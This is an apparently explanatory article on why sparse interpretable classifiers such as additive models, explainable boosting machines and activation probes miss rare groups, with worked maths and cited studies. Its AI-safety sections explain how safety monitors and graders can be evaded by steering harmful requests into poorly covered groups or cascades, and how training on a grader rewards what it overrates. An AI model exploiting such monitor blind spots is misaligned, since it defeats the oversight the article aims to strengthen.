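# Reliability of simple interpretable classifiers on rare cases and minority groups

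## Simple classifiers, rare cases and their use in AI monitoring

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as X-rays into "fracture" or "no fracture" and chatbot answers into "harmful" or "harmless". Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks or large ensembles of decision trees, and people cannot follow how they get from input to verdict. Simple interpretable classifiers are designed to avoid this problem by combining a modest number of meaningful inputs through sums or questions that a person can check. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) traces one kind, point-scoring rules, back to criminal justice work in the 1920s.

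Simple interpretable models often do about as well as complex ones on data in tables. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) compared several models at predicting deaths in intensive care, using a measure on which a perfect model scores 1. Two interpretable models scored 0.830 and 0.835, a deep neural network scored 0.832, and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.844. In predicting Californian house prices, however, the neural network's typical error was about an eighth smaller than that of the interpretable models.

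These are averages over all cases, and a model with a good average can still do badly on a few of them. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, warn that a model that uses few features can be accurate overall while ignoring a feature that matters only for a rare subpopulation, such as people with a rare disease. This warning is now relevant to AI safety as well as to medicine and lending, because developers use simple classifiers to monitor AI systems and grade their outputs.

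### The additive model

The main example of a readable model is the generalised additive model, or GAM, whose score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input feature:

g(E[y]) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fD(xD)

Here x1 to xD are the D features of a case, and y is the outcome, say 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. E[y] is the expected value of y given the features, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability p that the answer is harmful. The constant f0 is the baseline. Each remaining f is a shape function, a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the score.

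The link function g converts between a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, and the sum of the curves, which can be any number. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about +2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. A score s on the log-odds scale corresponds to a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

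Suppose a developer wants a monitor, a classifier that watches the inputs, outputs or internal activations of an AI system in use and flags harmful cases. This one looks for dangerous chemistry advice in a chatbot's answers. It has a baseline f0 of −4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%, and three invented shape functions:

| Feature of the answer | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
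| Numbered steps | none: −0.3; 1 to 5: +0.2; 6 or more: +0.9 |
| Hazardous substances named | none: −0.4; 1 or 2: +0.8; 3 or more: +2.3 |
| Phrase of refusal | absent: +0.2; present: −1.5 |

An answer with twelve steps, three hazardous substances and no refusal has a score of −4.0 + 0.9 + 2.3 + 0.2 = −0.6, which is a probability of about 35%. Adding "I can't help with that" to the top of the same answer lowers the score to −2.3 and the probability to 9%.

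The refusal phrase lowers the log-odds by 1.7 in every answer, regardless of what else the answer contains. This is sensible for most answers, since most that contain the phrase really are refusals. But some answers open with a refusal and then supply the recipe anyway, and their log-odds drop by the same amount. These answers are a rare group, meaning a small subset of cases, named or unnamed, in which the features relate to the outcome differently than in the rest. No single refusal curve can fit both these answers and the real refusals.

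One solution is to add terms that depend on two features at once. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula this way, with terms of the form fij(xi, xj). A term for refusal and numbered steps together could treat the mixed answers separately. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees, each using one feature, or two where the developer allows pairwise terms. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page gives the same basic formula for it. Training can either work through the features in turn or greedily pick the most useful one each time, and this choice affects rare groups.

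The GAM is attractive because its curves are the model. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the plotted graphs describe exactly how the model makes its prediction, rather than explaining it after the fact. Developers usually shift each curve so that its average contribution over the training data is zero, so a value below zero means "less risky than average". But *BAM* (2026), which proposes additive models of feature pairs, argues that free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own and restricts them to compact formulas.

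### Which simple classifiers a person can read

Logistic regression is a GAM in which every shape function is a straight line. Each additional hazardous substance would add the same amount to the log-odds. A person can read the weights one by one, but this takes some care. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

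A scoring rule goes further and allows only small whole numbers. Rudin and colleagues reprint one for sleep apnoea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. A total above 1 means a referral for testing. A man of 50 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 6 and is referred, while a woman with the same record scores 0 and is not. A reader can also work out that a woman under 60 without hypertension is never referred, because her highest possible total is −2. The table therefore helps the reader identify a group to check, but finding out whether the rule misses many sick women requires data on patients.

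Short decision trees replace the sum with a series of checks, each depending on the result of the previous one. For example, a tree might check whether an answer contains a refusal and, if it does, whether it also contains numbered steps. A tree can therefore easily handle an answer that combines a refusal with a recipe, provided that one of its few branches covers that case.

The simple classifiers that developers most often use as AI monitors are a different kind, called activation probes. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind, a baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up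 the products for each token and averages the sums over all the tokens. With a constant added and the same conversion from log-odds to probability, this is logistic regression with activations as inputs.

A linear probe is simple, but no person can interpret it because its inputs are unlabelled numbers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the open model studied in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the list of activations for each token has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe has 8,192 weights. An auditor would learn nothing from reading those weights, because entry 4,071 has no plain meaning of the kind that "body mass index" has. Lipton's notion of decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, which rules out models with anonymous features. Some probes are also less simple, with small neural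 networks inside or learned rules for weighting the tokens.

Even small models with labelled inputs vary in how easily people can read them. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what a model would predict, and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. The models had two to five inputs, and guessing would have been right half the time. Participants got the right answer 77% of the time for decision trees, 64% for logistic regression and 60% for tiny neural networks. The researchers had also planned to test models with ten inputs, but dropped them after a pilot because people took too long. The test measured arithmetic more than insight, since participants did not have to judge whether a model made sense. Still, more than a third of the answers for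 logistic regression were wrong even with at most five inputs, so publishing a model's formula does not guarantee that the people it affects can check it.

### Errors and thresholds

To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, someone sets a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. The chemistry answer, with a probability of 35%, is flagged at a threshold of 30% but not at 50%.

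Recall is the share of truly positive cases, here the harmful ones, that the classifier flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of positive cases it doesn't flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of truly negative cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false alarm rate but never lower either, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false alarm rate. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where an AI's response could lead to significant harm. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations. The best of the language models they tried, which need much more compute, caught 55%.

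Even with a 1% false alarm rate, most flags can be wrong if prevalence, the share of all cases that belong to a group or have a property, is low. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes, a probe that detects 43% of them at this false alarm rate would correctly flag 43 conversations and wrongly flag 999, so about 24 of every 25 flags would be mistaken. This is why developers who intend to block or interrupt users set high thresholds, but raising the threshold mainly causes the probe to miss harmful cases with middling scores.

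### Three kinds of rarity

The hundred conversations in that example are a rare outcome. When one case in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate despite missing every harmful case, so accuracy is a worthless measure. Reporting recall and the false alarm rate separately avoids this problem, because recall is the share of harmful cases flagged and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged.

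Recall for an outcome as a whole can hide poor performance on a rare kind of case within it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a neural network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures, and had a radiologist sort the 643 fractures in the test by type. Recall was 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% on the 81 fractures labelled "cervical". The network missed about twelve fractures in total, and about seven of these were in the cervical group, which made up only 13% of the fractures. The network was a complex model, so the problem is not limited to simple ones. It became visible only after the fractures were sorted. As *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) observes, such subclasses often have no labels, and sometimes nobody has identified them at all. For an AI monitor,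 a comparable subclass might be harmful requests in a language that hardly appears in the training data.

A minority population is a group of people, or of their cases, that includes both positives and negatives. A classifier can therefore fail the group by missing positives or by raising false alarms about negatives. Labels are often available, but the group's small size makes errors hard to measure. Of the 6,172 defendants in the American COMPAS data on reoffending, which Chang and colleagues used, 31 were Asian and 11 Native American. In groups this small, one or two people can noticeably change the error rate.

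A case can be rare in more than one way. Harmful requests from speakers of a minority language are rare in three ways, so a test set of ordinary size may contain none.

### How an average hides a group

If 20 of 1,000 harmful outputs belong to a rare group, a monitor that catches 931 of the other 980 (95%) but only 4 of those 20 (20%) still has an overall recall of 93.5%.

A group with share s of the harmful cases lowers overall recall by s times the gap between its own recall and that of the rest. Here that is 0.02 × 0.75, or 1.5 percentage points. A monitor that missed the group entirely would still have an overall recall of 93.1%. With a test set of 200 harmful cases, chance alone typically moves a recall near 95% by about 1.5 points, so the drop caused by near-total failure on the group is no larger than chance variation.

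Comparing models by their averages can make matters worse. Suppose a new version catches 97% of the ordinary harmful cases and none of the rare group. Its overall recall is 95.1%, and a developer who looks only at that figure will replace the old version with it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same problem in public comparisons of AI models, which rarely break results down by group.

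The summaries people use to interpret a model also rely on averages. Bosschieter and colleagues give the usual definition of a feature's importance in a GAM as the absolute size of its contribution, averaged over the training data. Consider a feature that adds 3 to the log-odds of one case in 200, multiplying the odds by about twenty, and adds nothing to the others. Once its curve is centred on zero, its importance is about 0.03. A feature that shifts every case up or down by only 0.1 has an importance of 0.1, about three times as high. Anyone who simplifies the model by removing the lowest-ranked features will therefore cut the feature on which the rare cases depend.

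### Why developers want simple monitors and graders

Companies use probes for monitoring mainly because they are cheap to run. A company that uses a second language model to check the first pays to run both. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes need about a million times less computation than language-model monitors. Anthropic, in *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports cutting the computing overhead of safety classifiers in its deployed systems from 23.7% to about 1%. Probes are also fast enough to score an answer while the model is still writing it.

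Only the readable models have the further advantage of being auditable. A reviewer can question the points in a scoring rule or the curves of a GAM before anyone relies on them. Rudin and colleagues say that such models let people decide whether to trust them, but do not create trust. Auditability is especially appealing for graders, which are models that score AI outputs for evaluation or training. A small additive model can combine the scores of several AI judges, and reviewers can see how much each one counted.

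Rare cases matter more in these uses than their share of a test set suggests, because that share can change once the classifier is in use. People who want harmful answers look for phrasings that get past a monitor. If they discovered the weak group in the example above and half of all harmful requests came to fall in it, overall recall would drop from 93.5% to 57.5% with no change in the monitor. The danger is greatest in a cascade, where a classifier that uses little compute checks every case and passes only some to one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues note that if an attacker can make the weak model confident that a request is safe, the stronger model never receives it. With graders, the share can change even without an attacker. A developer who trains an AI system on a grader's scores rewards whatever the grader overrates, so a kind of output that was rare when the developer tested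 the grader may become common during training.

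## How a sparse additive model comes to ignore a rare group

Fitting an additive model means finding the curves that minimize the total error over all training cases, usually with a penalty for complexity. A feature that matters only to a few people can reduce that total by no more than the error on those people. The penalty is part of the reason fitted models tend to rely on few features, which is called feature sparsity. A rare feature is left out if it reduces the total error by less than the penalty for including it.

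### The prevalence-effect threshold

Let the outcome be a number, say a severity score from human raters. One yes/no feature has prevalence p, raises the outcome by d on average, and is independent of all the other features. (From here on, p is a prevalence and not a predicted probability.)

Suppose the model leaves this feature out. Its baseline then absorbs the average effect, pd, and that amount goes into every prediction. Cases with the feature should have received d and got pd, so the model underrates them by (1 − p)d. Cases without it should have received nothing, so the model overrates them by pd. Weighting the two squared errors by their shares gives the extra mean squared error:

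p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

Including the feature lowers the mean squared error by the same amount. If there are n cases, and each feature in the model adds a penalty L to the summed squared error, the feature stays only if

n·p(1 − p)d² > L

Take 10,000 cases, a penalty of 20 and two candidate features:

| | Common weak feature | Rare strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence p | 0.5 | 0.005 |
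| Effect d | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cases with the feature | 5,000 | 50 |
| Fall in summed squared error | 25 | 17.9 |
| Result when L = 20 | stays | goes |
| Error per case without the feature | 0.05 for everyone | about 0.6 for the 50, 0.003 for the rest |

The model therefore keeps a feature that reduces everyone's error by 0.05 and drops one that would have reduced the error for 50 people by about 0.6 each, which is the correct choice under the criterion used to fit it.

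Solving for d gives the smallest effect the model keeps, which is the square root of L / (n·p(1 − p)). In this example it is 0.09 for a feature that half the cases have, 0.63 at a prevalence of 0.5%, and 1.41 at 0.1%. If the outcome is yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, no effect can be larger than 1, so the model leaves out a term for a group of ten people (0.1%) even if membership fully determines the outcome. For a yes/no outcome, L is roughly the number of members a group needs before the model can include a term for it.

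These are expected gains, and the actual gains vary by chance from sample to sample. If the random variation in the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, the rare feature's gain would exceed the penalty in about three samples out of ten, and the common feature's gain would fall short in about one out of seven. Two developers with equally good data could therefore get different models. For a classifier trained on log-loss, the usual error measure for probabilities, the formula is more complicated, but for modest effects the gain is still proportional to p(1 − p) and to the square of the effect.

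More data solves the problem if L stays at 20, since 11,200 cases would be enough here. But many methods add the penalty to the average error rather than the sum. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, minimise the mean loss plus a constant λ0 for every non-zero coefficient. Multiplying through by n gives L = nλ0, which grows with the data. At λ0 = 0.002 the model leaves out the rare feature with ten thousand cases and also with ten million, unless the developer lowers λ0. (Their loss is exponential, not squared, so the exact figures would differ, but n cancels in the same way.) Their curves also consist of steps, with a separate penalty for each, so a group in the middle of a feature's range incurs two penalties, one for the step up and one for the step down.

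A cap on the number of features has a similar effect. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes this approach, best subset selection, as minimising prediction error with at most k non-zero coefficients. For independent features, that means choosing those with the k largest values of p(1 − p)d². If k = 1, the common feature above is chosen because its value is 0.0025, compared with 0.0018 for the rare one. The rare feature would need an effect above 0.71 to be chosen instead.

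### How the lasso treats the same two features

The lasso penalises the size of coefficients rather than their number. It minimises half the summed squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. A coefficient's size depends on the units of its feature, so developers usually rescale the features first. The choice of scale matters a great deal for rare features.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked this out for yes/no features. Suppose the developer centres the feature and divides it by some scale s. As its coefficient moves away from zero, the error term starts to fall at a rate of n·p(1 − p)|d| / s, while the penalty rises at a rate of λ. The coefficient leaves zero only if the first rate is higher. This holds exactly for independent features without noise. With s = 1, meaning no rescaling, the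 test depends on p(1 − p)|d|. Standardisation divides by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)), so the test depends on √(p(1 − p))·|d|. For the two features above, with n = 10,000:

| Scaling | Feature survives if λ is below | Common weak feature | Rare strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n·p(1 − p)·d | 250 | 30 |
| By standard deviation | n·√(p(1 − p))·d | 500 | 423 |
| By variance | n·d | 1,000 | 6,000 |

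Without rescaling, the rare feature does far worse than under a penalty per feature, because its prevalence still counts in full but its effect is no longer squared. Standardising the features restores the earlier order, because the test then uses the square root of p(1 − p)d². The common feature still stays in the model under a slightly stronger penalty than the rare one does.

The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. With no rescaling and λ = 20, both features stay in the model, but the common one's coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0.092 and the rare one's from 0.6 to 0.2. Someone reading this model would see the rare feature with the right sign, yet the prediction for each of the 50 people would still be off by 0.4. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, never drops a feature, but it shrinks the coefficients of rare ones in a similar way when the developer doesn't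 standardise.

Larsson and Wallin confirmed the pattern in simulations with 500 cases and 1,000 yes/no features. Twenty features had a true effect of 1, and their split between yes and no ranged from even to 99:1. Without rescaling, the estimate for the most unbalanced of these was consistently zero. The choice of scaling also had a large effect on real data. In a dataset called triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardisation all had coefficients of zero when they instead divided each feature by its largest absolute value.

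Dividing by the variance removes prevalence from the test, but as a feature gets rarer, the variance of its estimated coefficient grows without limit, and in the extreme the lasso selects the feature whether or not it has any effect. Standardisation also fails at this extreme, because the chance of selection tends to the same value for a decisive feature as for a useless one. Larsson and Wallin suggest treating the scaling as a setting to tune, which is reasonable, but tuning it on average error brings the original problem back.

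There is a limit behind this trade-off that no choice of scale can remove. Yan and Bien (2018), in *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions*, considered ordinary least squares with no penalty. If only k cases have a feature and k stays fixed while the dataset grows, the estimated effect does not converge to the true effect. With five such cases and outcome noise of standard deviation 0.5, the estimate is off by more than 0.3 at least 18% of the time, even if there are a million other cases, because the effective sample size is the number of group members. *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (2026) studies a milder case, in which that number keeps growing but more slowly than the dataset. The estimates can then converge, but those for rare features converge more slowly.

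Yan and Bien also predicted hotel ratings from the adjectives in TripAdvisor reviews. More than 90% of the 7,787 adjectives appeared in fewer than 0.5% of reviews. When they trained the lasso on 1,700 reviews, the rarest word it selected was "filthy", which appeared in eight of them (0.47%). It gave weight to "loud" and "heard" but none to "blaring", "banging" or "screaming". A method that pools rare words of similar meaning did use them, and its mean squared error was 0.870, against the lasso's 0.894. With all 169,987 training reviews, the errors were closer, at 0.729 against 0.731. A developer comparing average errors would hardly notice whether the model used the rare words.

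### Greedy and cyclic boosting

An EBM needs no explicit charge per feature to end up sparse, because the order of training can have the same effect. Boosting builds the curves in small steps:

1. Start with the average outcome as the prediction for every case.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the current predictions.
3. Choose a feature and fit a small tree to the residuals, using that feature alone.
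4. Add a small fraction of the tree's output, set by the learning rate, to that feature's curve, and return to step 2.

The two versions differ in step 3. Cyclic boosting takes the features in turn. According to InterpretML, the software library that provides EBMs, cycling at a very low learning rate keeps the order of features from mattering and reduces the problems that correlated features cause. Greedy boosting picks whichever feature would lower the error most. For a yes/no feature, the reduction in error is n·p(1 − p)r², where r is the part of the effect not yet captured by the feature's curve, so the threshold formula also determines which feature is picked next.

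In a hypothetical example, ten common features each have a prevalence of 50% and an effect of 0.3, while the rare feature has a prevalence of 0.5% and an effect of 0.6. All are independent, and each step closes 1.5% of the remaining gap between the chosen feature's learned and true effects. Over 10,000 cases, the available gain is initially 225 for each common feature and 17.9 for the rare one. Greedy boosting therefore updates only the common features until each of their gains has fallen below 17.9, which takes 84 steps per feature. The rare feature gets its first update after 840 steps. Cyclic boosting would have updated it 76 times by then, enough to learn an effect of about 0.41 out of 0.6.

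Greedy boosting will eventually learn the rare effect too, unless training stops first. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which small trees "compete for splits" in this greedy way. For numerical outcomes, the method chooses the split that most reduces the summed squared error. The developer ends training by capping the number of splits or by requiring each split to reduce the error by a minimum amount, and this minimum plays the same role as L.

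Correlation between features can also make the loss permanent. The example so far assumed that the rare feature was independent of the others. If the other features can predict a share R² of its variation, the gain from adding it to a linear model that already contains them shrinks to (1 − R²) times its former value. With R² at 0.8, the gain in the example falls from 17.9 to 3.6. A greedy method is likely to add the stronger, correlated features first, and they absorb part of the rare feature's signal. Chang and colleagues built a greedy version of the EBM and expected it to behave this way, putting little or no weight on features whose signal stronger ones can carry. The result depends on the method's inductive bias, meaning which models it tends to produce when several fit the data about equally well. Predictions may still be decent for group members whom the correlated features describe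 well, but not for the others.

This distinction matters in practice because the standard software has changed. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, greedy steps became part of the default training in February 2024. In the GitHub thread *Some hyperparameter questions*, a maintainer explains that a cyclic sweep visits every feature and records how much each would gain from another step. The program then takes a batch of steps on the features with the highest recorded gains before another sweep refreshes the records. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* now gives a default `greedy_ratio` of 10, so a model with 100 features takes about 1,000 greedy steps between sweeps. Another setting, `cyclic_progress`, defaults to 0, so the sweeps update the records without changing the curves.

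Every step that changes a default EBM is therefore now greedy. Chang and colleagues tested and recommended a cyclic EBM, partly because cyclic training spreads weight over more features. A developer who follows their advice and installs the current version gets something closer to the greedy variant they warned about, though not identical to it. According to InterpretML's documentation, setting `greedy_ratio` to 0 restores training similar to the old kind. The cyclic sweeps change the model only if `cyclic_progress` is also on.

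The maintainer gives a good reason for the change, explaining that purely cyclic training tended to overfit some features and underfit others, and that some of the jaggedness in EBM curves seemed to come from late overfitting. Cyclic training gives a feature that 50 people have as many turns as one that 5,000 people have, including turns when only noise is left to learn. This lets the model consider the rare feature early, but it doesn't make what the model learns about that feature reliable.

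### Smoothing and flat-curve penalties

A model can have a prominent curve for a feature and still predict poorly for a rare group if the group occupies a narrow stretch of that curve. For example, age may matter across its whole range, while people of one particular age have an unusual risk that the curve misses.

Some methods, such as the fused lasso additive model (FLAM) in Chang and colleagues' comparison, penalise each jump between neighbouring values of a curve. Suppose the penalty is λ times the total size of the jumps, the error term is half the summed squared error, and m people in the middle of the range have outcomes that are d higher than their neighbours'. To fit them, the curve must rise and fall again, so a bump of height h adds 2λh to the penalty. If there is plenty of data on both sides, the best height is d − 2λ/m, or zero when m·d is no more than 2λ. For 50 people with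 an effect of 0.6, a λ of 10 cuts the bump to 0.2, and a λ of 15 flattens it completely. A single step of 0.1 that divides the 10,000 cases in half would not be flattened until λ reached 250. A rare group at the end of the range is shrunk less than one in the middle, because the curve needs only one jump to reach it.

Smoothing splines, the classic way to fit a GAM, penalise bending, so they can spread a narrow group's effect over its neighbours and make the predictions wrong for both. Chang and colleagues found an example in intensive-care records. Doctors often hadn't measured oxygen absorption in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Risk therefore dropped sharply at exactly 332. The spline could not follow the drop, became distorted between 300 and 600, and underestimated the risk of other patients in that range. FLAM captured the drop, presumably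 because so many patients shared the value. Neither method captured the smaller dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, where doctors probably begin more aggressive treatment.

The tree-based EBM showed all of these features. But the sensitivity that lets tree-based models detect small groups also produces some false ones. When the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, these models still showed an abrupt jump near 225.

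EBMs now also use smoothing. By default, training starts with heavily regularised rounds, 75 for classification and 500 for regression, which set the basic shape of each curve before later rounds add finer detail.

### Bins, leaves and early stopping

Analysts remove some rare features before fitting a model. Yan and Bien note that they commonly do this with rare words. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) examines how a prevalence cut-off affects different groups. The cut-off that gave the best accuracy on held-out data removed features with a prevalence below 2%. The majority group kept 93.5% of its features on average, while one minority group kept 70.8%, because more of its members' features were particular to them.

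An EBM then sorts the values of each continuous feature that passes this stage into bins and gives each bin one score. By default, each bin holds about the same number of cases. With the default maximum of 1,024 bins, a dataset of 10,000 cases has about ten per bin, few enough to pick out a group of 50. With a million cases, each bin holds nearly 1,000. If all 50 members of the group fall into one such bin and have an effect of 0.6, the bin's average rises by only 0.03. Pairwise terms use at most 64 bins per feature, so this dilution starts at much smaller sample sizes.

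When a category such as a language or country has fewer than ten cases, InterpretML by default merges it with other small categories. If one language with few cases raises the risk by 0.6 and another with the same number lowers it by 0.6, the merged category shows no effect.

Each leaf of the trees must also contain at least four training cases. A default EBM averages 14 models, each trained with 15% of the data held out for validation. If a group has exactly four members, all four are in the training data for only about half of the models (0.85⁴ = 0.52). In the rest, no leaf can isolate the group, and averaging dilutes whatever the other models learned about it.

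Those validation cases determine when training stops. The program measures the overall error on them after each round and, by default, stops once 100 rounds have passed without sufficient improvement. Training can therefore end while the model is still getting better on a rare group, if overfitting elsewhere outweighs that improvement. If the group has 50 members, a validation set contains seven or eight of them on average. If it has five, the validation set contains none of them 44% of the time, and what the model learns about the group then lowers the measured error only if it also helps other cases.

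A developer can change all of these settings, but InterpretML's tuning advice concerns overall accuracy and fitting time. According to that advice, for instance, the minimum leaf size seems to have little effect on larger datasets. The setting may well have little effect on average accuracy but still affect predictions for a group of four.

### Effects that a sum of curves cannot express

Even with no penalty, no early stopping and unlimited data, an additive model can fail on a group distinguished by a combination of features, such as the answers that open with a refusal and then supply the recipe.

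Say that 10% of requests to a chatbot use role-play and, independently, 10% are in a certain language. Severity rises by d only when a request has both properties, which is true of 1% of requests. Among role-play requests, one in ten is in that language, so role-play appears to raise severity by 0.1d on average. By the same reasoning, so does the language. The best additive fit under squared loss gives each feature 0.1d and lowers the baseline by 0.01d to keep the overall average right:

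| Request | Share of cases | True effect | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play in the language | 1% | d | 0.19d |
| Only one of the two | 18% | 0 | 0.09d |
| Neither | 81% | 0 | −0.01d |

The model misses four fifths of the effect in the requests where it is real, and wrongly adds part of that effect to 18 times as many requests that don't have it. A monitor with these curves would overlook dangerous requests and overestimate the risk of ordinary ones in that language.

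A sparse model may drop both features and score the dangerous 1% like everyone else. With 10,000 cases, each feature's curve lowers the summed squared error by 9d², which is less than a penalty of 20 for any effect d up to 1.49.

A pairwise term can represent the effect exactly if the search for pairs finds it. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced FAST, the search method that EBMs use. FAST first fits the single-feature curves and takes the residuals. For each pair of features, it then tries different cuts, one per feature, that divide the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It ranks the pairs by how much their best cuts reduce the total squared error.

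For independent yes/no features with prevalence p1 and p2, that reduction is n·p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)·d², so it now depends on the prevalence of both features. In the role-play example, with d = 0.6 and 10,000 cases, the reduction is 29. A pair of features that each apply to half the cases, with a joint effect of 0.25, reduces the error by 39 and so ranks higher. Yet leaving out the common pair would put every prediction off by about 0.06, while leaving out the rare pair would put 100 predictions off by 0.49.

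Whether the lower rank matters depends on how many pairs the model includes. InterpretML's current default for classification is three times the number of features. With seven features or fewer, that covers every possible pair, so the rank makes no difference. With 100 features, it covers only 300 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Fitting interactions with the lasso does not avoid the problem. Larsson and Wallin simulated the product of a yes/no feature and a continuous one, and found that the common practice of standardising the product selected the right model only when the yes/no feature was nearly balanced.

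Ranking pairs by total error helps protect against false discoveries. Lou and colleagues point out that some other methods of detecting interactions report spurious ones in regions with little data. Two independent features that each have a prevalence of 2% occur together in about four of 10,000 cases, and the average of four residuals can easily be large by chance. With thousands of pairs to search, a ranking by average effect would put many of these chance results near the top. A ranking by total error avoids most of them, but it doesn't distinguish them from real effects in groups of the same size.

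FAST's two cuts on a pair of continuous features form a cross, as the maintainer notes on GitHub, so a small group in the middle of both ranges always shares its quadrant with many other cases, whose residuals dilute the signal. The automatic search also doesn't cover effects that require three features at once. InterpretML accepts a three-way term if the developer names it, but someone must already suspect that the combination matters.

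## What experiments on additive models found

Chang and colleagues provide the main evidence on whether sparse training harms small groups in practice. They trained nine kinds of GAM on ten datasets, and for two of the datasets they compared a greedy and a cyclic EBM separately for each race.

### The models and the data

All ten datasets have yes/no outcomes. Six are medical, and the others cover income (Adult, from the US census), reoffending (COMPAS), card fraud and customers who cancel a subscription. The datasets range in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions and have 6 to 57 features. The researchers split each dataset at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, repeated this five times and averaged the results.

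The two models that matter most here are the EBM, which was then cyclic, and its greedy variant, EBM-BF ("best first"). Two others came from XGBoost, restricted to trees with a single split so that it could not combine features. XGB picked features greedily, while XGB-L2 gave each tree one randomly chosen feature. The remaining GAMs were the fused lasso (FLAM), cubic splines, logistic regression and two crude baselines that cut each feature into bins. For comparison, the researchers trained two models that can combine features, a random forest and XGBoost with deeper trees.

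They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. The averages over the ten datasets were close:

| Model | How it treats features | Average AUC (%) | Feature density (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGB-L2 | random choice | 86.5 | 21.7 |
| EBM | in turn | 86.6 | 20.4 |
| Logistic regression | straight lines | 85.3 | 19.4 |
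| Spline | smooth curves | 86.5 | 19.3 |
| XGB | greedy choice | 86.6 | 18.8 |
| FLAM | penalty on jumps | 86.4 | 17.2 |
| EBM-BF | greedy choice | 86.2 | 16.2 |

The deeper XGBoost model also averaged 86.6 and the random forest 85.5, so combining features did not help on most of these datasets. One exception was MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records, where the random forest scored 86.0 and the best GAM scored 83.5.

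EBM-BF was less accurate than the EBM on nine of the ten datasets, though usually by less than the variation between runs. A developer choosing by AUC would have slightly preferred the EBM and had little reason to suspect a serious problem with EBM-BF.

### Measuring how many features a model uses

The last column of the table is a measure that Chang and colleagues devised to show how widely a trained model spreads its predictions over its features. It works as follows:

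1. Remove every curve, keep only the baseline f0, and call the resulting test error 100.
2. Put back the curve that most reduces the error on the validation data, and measure the test error again.
3. Repeat until all the curves are back, and call the final test error 0.
4. Plot the error against the share of features restored, and take the area under the line.

If every feature contributes equally, the error falls in a straight line and the density is 50. If instead the first of four features removes 80% of the removable error, the second 10% and the last two 5% each, the density is about 21, close to the EBM's average.

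The EBM had a higher density than EBM-BF on all ten datasets. The gap was widest on card fraud, at 26.9 against 15.8, and narrowest on Support2, a set of hospital records, at 12.4 against 11.7. This is good evidence that greedy training makes an EBM sparser, as expected. But greedy methods were not always sparser than cyclic ones. On Adult, the greedy XGB had a density of 29.0, higher than the cyclic EBM's 27.1. XGB-L2 used even more features there, with a density of 33.9, but had a lower AUC than XGB, at 91.7 against 92.8.

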